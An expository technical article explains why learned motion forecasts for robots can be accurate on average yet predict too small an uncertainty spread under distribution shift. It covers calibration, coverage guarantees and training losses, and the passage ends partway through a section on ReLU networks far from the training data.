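# Overconfident forecasts under distribution shift: how an accurate prediction can leave too small a safety margin

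## What are a forecast, a prediction region and a safety margin?

Probabilistic motion forecasting predicts where a person, vehicle or other moving object will be a short time ahead and estimates how far off that prediction may be. Robots and automated vehicles use such forecasts to keep their distance. The planner, the software that chooses the machine's path, takes the object's expected position from the prediction and sets the size of the gap from the estimated error. In much current work, a neural network trained on recordings of past motion produces both. When motion is unlike those recordings, the estimated error is often too small, so the planner leaves too small a gap, even where the forecaster's average error is low.

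A robot arm that shares a bench with a worker must keep clear of the worker's hand. To do this without constantly stopping, its controller must predict roughly where the hand will be in half a second. Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025) built almost exactly this system in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*. A desktop infrared sensor measures the position of the palm 30 times a second. A small recurrent network takes the recent positions and outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate at each future step, and the arm adjusts its path accordingly.

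### The region around a forecast

The mean forecast μ is the central prediction, here one point in space. The spread is the predicted size of the error around it. Along one axis, the spread is a standard deviation σ. In three dimensions, it is a covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance along each axis and shows how errors on different axes vary together. The mean and the spread both depend on the input, so the forecast can have a small spread for a slow, smooth reach and a large one for a hesitant reach.

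A prediction region is a set of positions that should contain the true one with a stated probability, the nominal level, written 1 − α. If the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the region along one axis is the interval

$$\mu \pm \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2)\,\sigma,$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 95% that number is 1.96. With more dimensions the interval becomes an ellipsoid, made up of all positions y for which

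$$(y-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu) \le \chi^2_k(1-\alpha).$$

The left side is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean in units of the spread. The right side comes from the chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, one for each dimension. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) applies this rule to pedestrians on the ground, where k is 2. In two dimensions, a one-standard-deviation region holds only 39% of cases, compared with 68% in one dimension. For the hand, k is 3 and the 95% region extends to 2.8 standard deviations. If the predicted spread is 2 cm in every direction, the region is a ball of radius 5.6 cm.

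A plan needs such a region for every time step in the half second, not just the last. At 30 steps a second that makes 15 regions, which together form a tube. The hand is usually less likely to stay inside the whole tube than inside any one region. If each region contains the hand with probability 95%, and if misses were independent, the hand would stay inside all 15 only 46% of the time. A hand that has left one region is probably outside the next one too, so the true figure is usually higher, but it can't be calculated from the 95% alone.

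In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single region missed and how often a forecast contained at least one miss. Their system forecasts 13 body joints at 10 time steps, so each forecast has 130 regions. It sets their sizes by conformal calibration, which uses errors on held-out data. When each region was sized separately at a nominal 99.99%, a single region missed in 0.016% of cases, but 1.3% of forecasts contained at least one miss. Sizing all 130 together reduced the share of forecasts with a miss to 0.046% and increased the median region from 0.09 to 0.41 cubic metres.

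### From region to distance

The most common way to turn a region into a clearance is a chance constraint, a rule that the planner may choose only paths on which the probability of collision stays below a limit δ. Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, use a standard version for a robot among pedestrians, and it carries over to the arm. Let p be the position of the arm, r the combined radius of arm and hand, and n the direction from the predicted hand to the arm. A collision requires the hand to come within r of the arm along that direction. For a Gaussian forecast, it is therefore enough that

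$$n^\top(p-\mu) \;\ge\; r + \Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)\sqrt{n^\top \Sigma\, n}.$$

The left side is the distance from the arm to the predicted hand. On the right, r accounts for the width of the bodies, and the other term is the safety margin. With a spread of 2 cm, the margin is 3.3 cm at a limit of 5% and 6.2 cm at a limit of 0.1%. The formula doesn't include the actual error in the hand's predicted position, so if the spread is half as large as it should be, the margin is too, and the planner will still count the constraint as satisfied.

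Planners differ in what the limit applies to. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) applies it at each time step to all obstacles jointly. *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (2026), which includes the case of a robot arm working around a person's arms, bounds the collision probability over the whole planning horizon. *HMPCC* (2025) limits the probability that the distance between human and robot drops below a threshold, but adds a slack variable that relaxes the constraint as uncertainty grows with time. This keeps the robot moving but weakens the limit where the forecast is least certain.

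The clearance need not be proportional to the spread. In an example from *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025), cutting the obstacle's covariance tenfold reduces the spread (the standard deviation) by a factor of about 3.2 but only halves the clearance, from 1.72 m to 0.86 m. The clearance shrinks less because, in this formulation, the required number of standard deviations rises as the covariance falls.

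Another approach is to ensure that the robot can always stop before it reaches the region. Thumm and colleagues feed their regions into a safety layer called SARA shield. At every control step, the shield constructs a short trajectory that follows the intended path for one step and then brakes to a standstill. The arm may proceed if the space it would sweep before stopping does not touch the space the person might occupy in the same interval. Otherwise, it continues on the last trajectory that passed the check, which also ends in a stop.

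Without a forecast, such a check has to use a worst-case model of human movement. In the safety standard ISO 13855, a body part can move at 2 m/s in any direction, so after half a second the region is a ball of radius one metre around the hand's last position. Learned regions are useful because they can be smaller. Those of Thumm and colleagues had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than the regions from the worst-case model.

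In the hand-tracking system of Busellato and colleagues, the controller sets the safety margin by taking a fixed minimum distance and adding the predicted spread along the line between arm and hand, multiplied by a tuning factor. The added distance cannot exceed the minimum, so the required clearance can at most double, however uncertain the forecast is. The margin varies with the spread, but it does not correspond to a stated collision probability.

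### Coverage, calibration and overconfidence

Whether a region deserves its nominal level is something one can check by counting. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, define the coverage of a region C on N test cases as

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\{y_i \in C(x_i)\},$$

where x is the input, y the true outcome, and the indicator 𝕀 is 1 when the outcome falls inside the region and 0 when it does not. A forecaster is calibrated if its coverage equals 1 − α. It is overconfident if coverage falls below 1 − α because the regions are too small. The opposite fault, underconfidence, is less dangerous but not free. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out that a system which signals doubt in situations it could handle well is not very useful, and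 an arm that halts whenever a hand is on the bench would soon be switched off.

For forecasts one second ahead, Busellato and colleagues report coverage of 90.7%, 94.3% and 97.6% at nominal levels of 90%, 95% and 99%. The hand therefore leaves the 99% region 2.4 times as often as it should, although the shortfall is modest in percentage points, as they describe it. Thumm and colleagues found that Gaussian regions with a nominal level of 99.99% missed 0.68% of the time, 68 times the permitted rate. Both tests used data of the same kind as the training data. Accuracy at these high levels matters most for certification, which commonly requires showing that a collaborative robot's probability of dangerous failure is below one in a million per hour.

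Coverage is an average over all the cases counted. Suppose that one reach in ten is fast, and that the region contains the hand in 60% of fast reaches and 98.9% of the others. Overall coverage is then 95%, so a forecaster with a nominal level of 95% appears calibrated even though its region misses the hand in two of every five fast reaches.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The spread should account for two different things. A worker whose hand is moving towards two bins may go to either one, and more recordings of the same kind will not reveal which. This is aleatoric uncertainty. A worker may also kneel to pick up a dropped tool, a movement absent from the training data, and here the error comes from what the network failed to learn. That is epistemic uncertainty, and relevant recordings would reduce it. (The boundary depends on the inputs. A camera on the worker's gaze might well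 settle the question of the bins.)

The law of total variance separates the two. Many settings θ of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, and for a given input x,

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,\theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,\theta]\big).$$

The first term, the average of the variances that the different settings predict, represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the variance of their mean forecasts, represents epistemic uncertainty. Nayak and Eskandarian compute both from a deep ensemble, which in their case is a group of three separately trained networks. If three such networks predict the hand's position along one axis as 30, 31 and 35 cm, each with a spread of 2 cm, the average variance is 4 cm² and the variance of the means is 4.7 cm². The combined spread is the square root of their sum, 8.7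 cm², or 2.9 cm.

A single network has no second term, and Gustafsson and colleagues note that a Gaussian model of this sort captures only aleatoric uncertainty. Papers do not always use these terms consistently. Busellato and colleagues, for example, describe the uncertainty in their controller as epistemic, although it comes from the variance output of one network and is therefore aleatoric under the definitions above.

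### What the usual error scores measure

Papers on motion forecasting mostly rank methods by three scores. With T future steps, the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \mu_t - y_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \mu_T - y_T\rVert,$$

that is, the distance between predicted and true position averaged over the path, and the same distance at its end. For whole-body forecasts the usual score is the mean per-joint position error (MPJPE), which Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif (2025), in *Scriboora*, define as the distance between predicted and true joint positions at one time step, averaged over joints and persons. Many MPJPE figures concern relative pose, which leaves out the person's movement through the room. A planner that has to keep clear of a hand needs that movement too.

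None of these formulas contains σ or Σ, so multiplying or dividing every predicted spread by ten leaves all three scores unchanged. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues therefore argue that excellent results on such scores alone give little insight into the quality of a forecaster's predicted distribution.

The averages also hide the large errors that a safety margin is meant to cover. At half a second, the hand forecaster of Busellato and colleagues has an ADE of 1.6 cm and an FDE of 3.5 cm, which are small compared with a human hand. But the standard deviation of the final error is 4.8 cm, larger than its mean, so some forecasts must be off by far more than 3.5 cm. MPJPE also averages across joints, so small errors at the nearly motionless hips can offset a large error at the wrist.

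### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or calibrated on and the data it is used on. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on San Francisco roads and deployed in Boston in winter. The term "novel input" is narrower and refers to a single input unlike those in the training data. In motion forecasting, it helps to ask which part of the data has changed.

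The inputs themselves may be new, as with the kneeling worker or a reach much faster than any in the recordings. Researchers often create such shifts to study them. Gustafsson and colleagues train cell-counting networks on images with 50 to 150 cells and test them on images with 1 to 200. In another of their datasets, the training and test images come from different African countries. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues train on three recorded scenes of pedestrians and test on a fourth.

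The relation between past and future movement can also change while the inputs look the same. For example, the training recordings may show people reaching across an empty bench. With a moving robot arm beside them, some people may begin the same reach and then pull back. The first half of the movement matches the training data, so nothing in the input marks it as new, but the forecast of a completed reach is wrong. Tests on recorded data tend to miss this. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues evaluate a planner by inserting a simulated robot into recorded crowds, but the people in those recordings had no such robot in front of them when they walked.

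Finally, the way body positions are measured may change. *Human Motion Prediction via Test-domain-aware Adaptation* (2025) describes how joint positions in Human3.6M, the standard collection of motion recordings, come from markers on the subjects' bodies. Factory workers will rarely wear tracking suits, so a deployed system has to estimate poses from camera images, and its errors differ from the artificial noise used in earlier studies. Bermuth and colleagues found that forecasts became substantially worse when they replaced motion-capture input with poses estimated this way, and that further training on estimated poses recovered part of the lost accuracy.

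## How can a forecast be accurate and its safety margin too small?

*SPARC* (Hossain, Teusch and Müller, 2026) describes a way of adding a spread to forecasts of human motion, and warns that overconfident tubes can leave too little safety margin on novel movements even when the mean forecast is accurate. This warning makes sense only because "accurate" usually describes something other than the error on the particular movement being forecast. If the mean forecast for that movement were within 1 cm of the hand, shrinking the tube's radius from 5.6 cm to 2.8 cm would do no harm, because the tube would still contain the hand.

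### Two senses of an accurate mean

A mean forecast is accurate as an expected value, or unbiased, when it equals the average of all the positions the hand might take given the input. If the worker's hand is equally likely to go to either of two bins 40 cm apart, the correct mean forecast for the end of the reach is the midpoint, and no other single prediction has a smaller expected squared error. Yet the hand always ends up 20 cm away from it. If the network predicts a spread of 5 cm, its 95% interval extends 9.8 cm to each side and never contains the hand. With the true spread of 20 cm, the interval would extend 39 cm to each side and contain both bins. In a less extreme case, a new worker follows the usual paths with twice the usual variation, and the mean is still right but the margin is half what it should be.

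In papers, "accurate" more often means a low average error over a test set, which can hide a few very large errors. On those inputs the mean forecast is wrong, and the safety margin is too small because the predicted spread doesn't grow with the error.

### Coverage when the spread is too small

The loss of coverage in the first case follows from a short calculation. Along one axis, let the forecaster predict a spread σ while the errors are Gaussian with mean zero and a true spread of rσ. The prediction interval reaches zσ to each side, where z is 1.96 for a nominal 95%. Measured in true standard deviations, it reaches only z/r, so

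$$\text{coverage} = P\big(|y-\mu| \le z\sigma\big) = 2\,\Phi(z/r) - 1.$$

In k dimensions, let the true covariance be r²Σ. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then r² times a chi-squared variable, and

$$\text{coverage} = F_k\!\left(\frac{\chi^2_k(1-\alpha)}{r^2}\right),$$

where F_k is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-squared distribution. For k = 2 this simplifies to 1 − α^(1/r²). The table gives the results for several values of r.

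| True spread ÷ predicted spread | 95% interval, one dimension | 95% region, two dimensions | 95% region, three dimensions | 99.9% interval, one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1.25 | 88% | 85% | 83% | 99.2% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 74% | 68% | 97.2% |
| 2 | 67% | 53% | 42% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 49% | 28% | 17% | 72.7% |

The same mistake causes more misses in three dimensions because the hand can leave the region along any axis. It also multiplies the miss rate by a larger factor at high nominal levels. When the true spread is twice the predicted one, the miss rate of a 95% interval rises from 5% to 33%, about sevenfold, while that of a 99.9% interval rises from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold. Choosing a stricter nominal level is therefore a poor defence against a spread that is too small. With a predicted spread half the true size, an engineer would have to set the nominal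 level to 99.991% to get 95% coverage.

Quite small errors in the spread are enough to produce alarming numbers at these levels. If the errors were exactly Gaussian, a true spread 1.3 times the predicted one would account for the whole 68-fold excess of misses that Thumm and colleagues found. (Errors with heavier tails than a Gaussian would be another explanation, and the miss rate alone can't separate the two.)

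The column that applies depends on the planner. A chance constraint is a one-dimensional case in which only one side matters, because a hand moving away from the arm poses no danger. If the predicted spread is half its true value, a planner meant to limit the risk to 5% leaves a 21% chance that the hand crosses the margin. With a limit of 0.1%, the actual chance is 6%, about 60 times the limit.

A biased mean adds to this. If the mean forecast is off by b predicted standard deviations, coverage in one dimension becomes

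$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{z-b}{r}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-z-b}{r}\right).$$

If the predicted spread of 2 cm is correct but the predicted mean is consistently 2 cm off, a 95% interval covers 83% of outcomes. Coverage would be almost the same if the mean were unbiased and random scatter raised the root-mean-square error by the same amount. If the true spread is also twice the predicted one, coverage drops to 61%. For a one-sided margin, though, the direction of the bias matters greatly. If the margin is set for a 0.1% risk, a 2 cm bias that places the hand too far from the arm raises the risk to 1.8%, while the same bias in the other direction makes it negligible. When the hand reaches quickly toward the arm, a forecast that lags behind it is biased in the dangerous direction.

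Underestimating the spread has an even greater effect on a whole tube. To keep the hand inside all 15 regions of the half-second forecast with 95% probability, an engineer can give each region a nominal level of 99.67%, so that the 15 permitted miss rates add up to 5%. This works however the misses depend on each other. In three dimensions, each region extends to 3.7 predicted standard deviations. If the true spread is twice as large as predicted, the hand is outside each region with probability 33%. At least a third of all tubes fail, and the hand is outside for an average of five of the 15 steps.

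The probability stated for a "tube" can refer to individual intervals or to the whole trajectory. Hossain and colleagues build their main tubes from a separate interval for each coordinate of each joint at each step, and their 95% is the average coverage of those intervals. If misses were independent, all three coordinates of a single joint at a single step would fall inside their intervals only 86% of the time. Hossain and colleagues construct regions for the whole trajectory separately, as an option.

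### A low average with a few large errors

The other kind of accuracy hides the problem in the test set. Suppose that 2% of inputs are novel and that the errors on them are four times as large as usual, while the network predicts the same spread for every input. The mean absolute error rises by only 6%, since 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 4 = 1.06. A difference of that size between two forecasters would hardly attract attention. Coverage of the 95% intervals on the novel inputs is 2Φ(1.96/4) − 1, or 38%. But overall coverage is

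$$0.98 \times 95\% + 0.02 \times 38\% = 93.9\%,$$

which looks like a well-calibrated forecaster with a slight flaw.

The shortfall may not be visible in a test. Hossain and colleagues evaluate on 1,024 windows of motion, a normal size for such a test. With 1,024 independent cases, chance alone moves measured coverage by about 0.7 percentage points, so a drop of 1.1 points could be due to chance. If someone had marked the 20 or so novel cases beforehand, the fault would be obvious, because this forecaster covers only about eight of them and a calibrated one would cover about 19.

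Other scores are more sensitive. The root-mean-square error rises by 14%, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Stricter safety requirements also depend more on cases that barely affect the average error. With a margin meant to cover 99.9% of cases, the overall miss rate rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, and nine in ten misses fall on the novel inputs.

Real forecasters' errors have far heavier tails than this example assumes. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) examines a pretrained trajectory predictor using minADE₆, the average displacement error of the best of six candidate paths. The error is 0.374 over all cases and 7.38 on the hardest 1%, about 20 times as large. Selecting cases by difficulty makes some gap inevitable, but if all errors came from a single Gaussian along one axis, the largest 1% would average only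 3.6 times the overall mean. Extra training aimed at the difficult cases reduced the error on the hardest 1% to 2.29, so much of the tail came from how the network had learned and not from unpredictable movement. These figures cover only the mean forecasts, and whether a margin fails in the tail depends on whether the predicted spread grows there too.

### Marginal and conditional coverage

Two different probabilities are at work in the example of the novel inputs. Marginal coverage is the probability that the region contains the outcome when both the input and the outcome are random:

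$$P\{Y \in C(X)\} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Conditional coverage fixes the input:

$$P\{Y \in C(x) \mid X = x\} \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for (almost) every } x.$$

Marginal coverage is the average of conditional coverage over the inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The forecaster above has a conditional coverage of 95% on ordinary inputs and 38% on novel ones, which gives a marginal coverage of 93.9%.

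Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain the difference with the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the ranges are right for 95% of patients overall, but they could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older patients. A worker beside a robot arm is in the same position as a single patient, because a safety margin that was generous during the last thousand ordinary reaches may still be too small when the worker stumbles.

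Correcting the marginal figure does not help either. If the engineer notices the 93.9% and widens every interval by 5.5%, overall coverage returns to 95%, but coverage on the novel inputs rises only from 38% to 39%. Basic conformal calibration makes this same kind of correction, with one width for every case. If the corrected forecaster is moved to a workshop where a fifth of the reaches are novel, its marginal coverage falls to 85% because novel reaches have more weight in the average, although neither the network nor the accuracy of any single forecast has changed.

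*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found the same pattern in an audit of predictions for Alzheimer's disease. The prediction regions were too wide for the majority of patients, whose disease course was easy to predict, and too narrow for a high-risk minority. The two errors cancelled out, so neither was visible in the overall coverage.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) bounds how low coverage can go on some inputs while the marginal guarantee still holds. The bound assumes nothing about the data's distribution beyond that guarantee. For any share δ, at least 1 − δ of inputs have conditional coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With a nominal coverage of 95% (α = 0.05) and δ = 0.2, at least 80% of inputs have coverage of at least 75%. The bound falls to zero when δ is 5% or less, so regions with a 95% guarantee may never contain the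 outcome for one input in 20, and the guarantee ensures no minimum coverage for a group that makes up 2% of inputs.

Colombo also proposes measuring how much conditional coverage varies from input to input. On four standard datasets, four conformal methods with a nominal level of 95% had marginal coverage between 93% and 96%, and the estimated variance of their conditional coverage was between 0.007 and 0.015. The variance in the worked example above is 0.0065. Colombo's variances are therefore consistent with a group covered as poorly as the novel inputs in that example, but they don't show that such a group exists, because the estimate for each input uses only a few neighbouring cases and is noisy.

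The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets that might have been collected. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, calibrated an image classifier at a nominal 90% on 1,000 random images, and repeated this with 1,000 different draws. Mean coverage was 90.1%, but only 55% of the draws gave coverage of 90% or more. The shortfalls were small, and slightly larger prediction sets (2.0 labels on average instead of 1.8) raised that share to 90%. More calibration data reduces this problem but doesn't help a forecaster that uses the same interval width for easy and difficult inputs.

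### Why nobody can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions

Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage for each input separately, known as conditional coverage, without assumptions about the data's distribution. Barber and colleagues state the result for a method that learns from a finite number of independent cases from one distribution. If the method achieves conditional coverage of 1 − α whatever that distribution is, its prediction intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly. With continuous measurements such as the coordinates of a hand, that means practically every input.

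If the outcome space is bounded, the regions needn't be infinite, but they are just as useless. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, show that the regions' expected size must be at least 1 − α of the whole space. The proof compares the real world with a second one that differs only at a single input, x₀, where the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere in the space. The training data will almost surely not include x₀, so they are the same in both worlds, and the method produces the same region at x₀. In the second world, that region must contain the outcome with probability at least 1 − α. Because the outcome there is equally likely to be anywhere, the region must fill at least 1 − α of the space on average in both worlds.

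For the hand, the space is the worst-case model's ball, which has a radius of one metre and a volume of 4.2 cubic metres. A 95% guarantee of this kind would require a region averaging 4.0 cubic metres, so the learned forecast would contribute almost nothing. By comparison, the ellipsoid around a forecast with a spread of 2 cm has a volume of 0.7 litres.

The second world in the proof is far-fetched, since hands do not behave completely differently at one exact input and normally at all nearby inputs. The theorem shows that any guarantee of conditional coverage requires an assumption that rules out such worlds, not that conditional coverage is poor in practice. Barber and colleagues note that if the relation between input and outcome is smooth, methods can approach conditional coverage as the data grow. Tibshirani and colleagues give a case where it holds exactly with finite data, the textbook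 prediction interval for linear regression with Gaussian noise. That interval widens for inputs far from the training data, but it is valid there only if the linear relationship and the noise level stay the same where nobody has collected data, which is uncertain for a novel movement.

*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the conditional mean or median. Without assumptions, no one can certify that a mean forecast accurately estimates the expected value at one particular new input.

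A weaker requirement is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 2% of cases. Any method with 99.9% marginal coverage meets it, because even if all its misses fell on one such group, they would make up at most 0.1/2, or 5%, of that group. But in the worked example, a true marginal coverage of 99.9% requires intervals four times as wide as the original ones for every reach, even though only the novel reaches need that width. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better when the guarantee must hold for all distributions and all groups of that size.

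Forecasters can still protect groups chosen in advance. For each input, Barber and colleagues' method finds the interval width that each listed group containing it would need on held-out data, and uses the largest. The intervals are useful as long as the list is not too rich for the amount of data. The audit of Alzheimer's predictions also restored coverage for named high-risk groups, except some of the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) proves a bound, under further assumptions, for coverage of a whole forecast horizon within a group. The permitted error is inversely proportional to the group's share of cases, so it is 50 times as large for a group of 2% as for the whole population.

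An engineer can list groups such as fast reaches, left-handed workers or reaches past the arm, and collect recordings of each. But a worker kneeling to pick up a dropped tool belongs to a group only if somebody thought of that case beforehand, and the calibration data may contain no examples of it.

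## Why does a single network predict too little spread on unfamiliar inputs?

When a worker kneels to pick up a dropped tool, a large enough predicted spread would keep the worker safe even if the training data included no similar movement. Standard training doesn't ensure that the spread will be large enough, because it fits the spread to errors on the training data and leaves it largely arbitrary for other inputs.

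### Learning the spread from training errors

A network that outputs a mean and a spread usually learns both by minimising the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL). For one training point with outcome y, and leaving out a constant, this loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The first term falls as the spread shrinks, and the second rises when the error is large compared with the spread. The two balance where the derivative with respect to the variance is zero:

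$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma^2 = (y-\mu)^2.$$

The best variance to predict for a training point is therefore the square of its residual, the error that remains on that point. The network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so in practice it learns roughly the average squared residual among similar training points.

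Suppose a network fits its training reaches to 0.1 m but errs by 0.2 m on new ones, both measured as root-mean-square errors along one axis. It predicts a spread of 0.1 m, half the correct value, so its 95% intervals have the 67% coverage calculated earlier. This can happen even when the new reaches are not unusual. Training does not correct the spread because it computes the NLL on points the network has already fitted. On new reaches, the error would show up as a higher loss: halving the correct spread raises the expected NLL by 0.81, while doubling it adds only 0.32.

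Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, gives an exact expression for the gap, adapting a derivation by the statistician Bradley Efron. Let c be the mean forecast at a training input, y the outcome used in training and y′ a fresh outcome at the same input. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y'-c)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(y-c)^2\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,c).$$

The covariance is positive when the forecast moves towards the outcome in the training set. For example, in ordinary linear regression with p coefficients, n training cases and noise variance s², the mean squared residual is s²(1 − p/n) and the mean squared error on new outcomes is s²(1 + p/n). When p is 60% of n, the residuals understate the spread of errors on new outcomes by a factor of two. Neural networks often have more weights than training cases, but the number of weights is a poor guide to how closely a network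 fits the noise.

If a network can pass exactly through its training points, the loss has no minimum, because with a zero residual it falls without limit as σ approaches zero. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) calls maximum likelihood ill-posed for networks with this much capacity, so they need some form of regularisation. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) found that predicted variances shrank almost to zero on molecular, image and tabular data when no held-out data was used to correct them. (Heteroskedastic means that the spread varies with the input.) The networks often still ranked cases correctly by uncertainty, so multiplying the variances by one constant, chosen on held-out data, could restore the scale.

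Regier's experiments isolate the cause using neural posterior estimation, in which a network infers the hidden parameters of a simulation from its output. With a Gaussian output layer, this is the same regression problem as forecasting a hand. The experiments measure calibration by dividing the squared error by the predicted variance and averaging over test cases, which should give 1. In a run with 200 hidden parameters and 10,000 training examples, the mean forecast improved for 337 passes through the data while calibration got steadily worse. Under the usual rule, training stops at the best held-out NLL, which came at pass 278, when the mean was still improving but the spread was already too small.

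Across three synthetic problems, standard training gave ratios as high as 1.51. Regier then trained the spread only on errors from networks that had not been trained on the case, a procedure called cross-fitting, and the ratio came within a few percent of 1 in most tests. Using errors from networks that had been trained on the case left the mean forecasts unchanged but made the forecaster overconfident again, with a ratio of about 1.15.

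A ratio of 1.51 means that typical errors are 1.23 times the predicted spread, which would cut the coverage of a 95% interval to about 89%. Held-out data can correct this moderate shortfall, but they normally contain only familiar kinds of input, so the correction, like the uniform widening described earlier, does little for novel ones. One of Regier's test sets included a single case far beyond the training range, which dominated the ratio so strongly that Regier excluded the test set for every method, including cross-fitting.

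### Neglect of badly fitted points

The spread also affects how the network learns the mean. The gradient of the NLL with respect to the mean forecast is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\mu} = \frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2}.$$

Once the spread has adapted to the errors, σ² is about (y − μ)² and the size of the gradient is about 1/|y − μ|. A point with an error of 1 cm then produces a gradient 28 times as large as one with an error of 28 cm. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a vicious circle: the network fits the easy parts of the data first, its spread shrinks there, and the difficult parts influence further training less and less.

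One experiment trained a network on a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise of 0.01. With mean squared error as its loss, the network reached the best possible fit within 100,000 updates. With the negative log-likelihood (NLL), it still had not learned part of the curve after 10 million updates, and it treated the missing part as noise. The effect was the same as drawing each training point in the poorly fitted part with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, instead of the 1 in 1,000 of uniform sampling.

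Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by a power of its predicted variance:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta = \lfloor\sigma^{2\beta}\rfloor\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_\beta}{\partial\mu} = \frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}.$$

The training procedure treats the factor in brackets ⌊ ⌋ as a constant when it computes gradients. With β = 0 the loss is the ordinary NLL, and with β = 1 training updates the mean exactly as it would with the squared error. At β = 0.5, a calibrated network gives every point about the same influence on the mean, whether its error is 1 cm or 28 cm.

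Seitzer and colleagues compared the losses on two tasks in which a network predicts how an object will move. One is a simple simulation of an object sliding along a line, and the other simulates a robot arm picking up objects and putting them down. RMSE is the root-mean-square error on test data, and a higher log-likelihood is better.

| Training loss | Sliding object, RMSE | Sliding object, log-likelihood | Robot arm, RMSE | Robot arm, log-likelihood |
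|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL (β = 0) | 0.0192 | 7.97 | 0.00163 | 18.72 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.0064 | 9.28 | 0.00096 | 24.68 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 0.0074 | 6.58 | 0.00102 | 21.32 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0068 | none | 0.00103 | none |

In the sliding task, the NLL gave too little weight to the cases with non-trivial physical interactions, which matter most for a robot. The remedy doesn't help on every task. On estimating depth from photographs, β = 0.5 reduced the RMSE by less than 2% and worsened the log-likelihood from −4.52 to −7.50. On twelve standard regression datasets, plain squared error was among the most accurate losses on all twelve, β = 0.5 on seven and the NLL on five.

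*Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same suppressed gradient for data in which some outcomes are rare. But Jordahn and colleagues generally did not see the fault when they trained until the mean had converged. They suggest that earlier studies may have reported it because they stopped training too soon, at the best held-out NLL. That may explain some cases, but it is unlikely to explain the sine curve, where 10 million updates were not enough.

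None of this directly makes a safety margin too small. A network that treats a difficult movement as noise predicts a large spread for it, so the robot keeps a wide distance from a poorly forecast hand. And β-NLL does not cure spreads learned from training residuals, because it still computes mean and variance errors on the same points. Regier found that it changed little on the 200-dimensional problem. (Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues take a different route and use a loss that targets calibration itself.)

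### What happens beyond the training data

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that an input which grows in a fixed direction eventually stays in one region. This is because a straight line cannot return to a convex region it has left, and the number of regions is finite.

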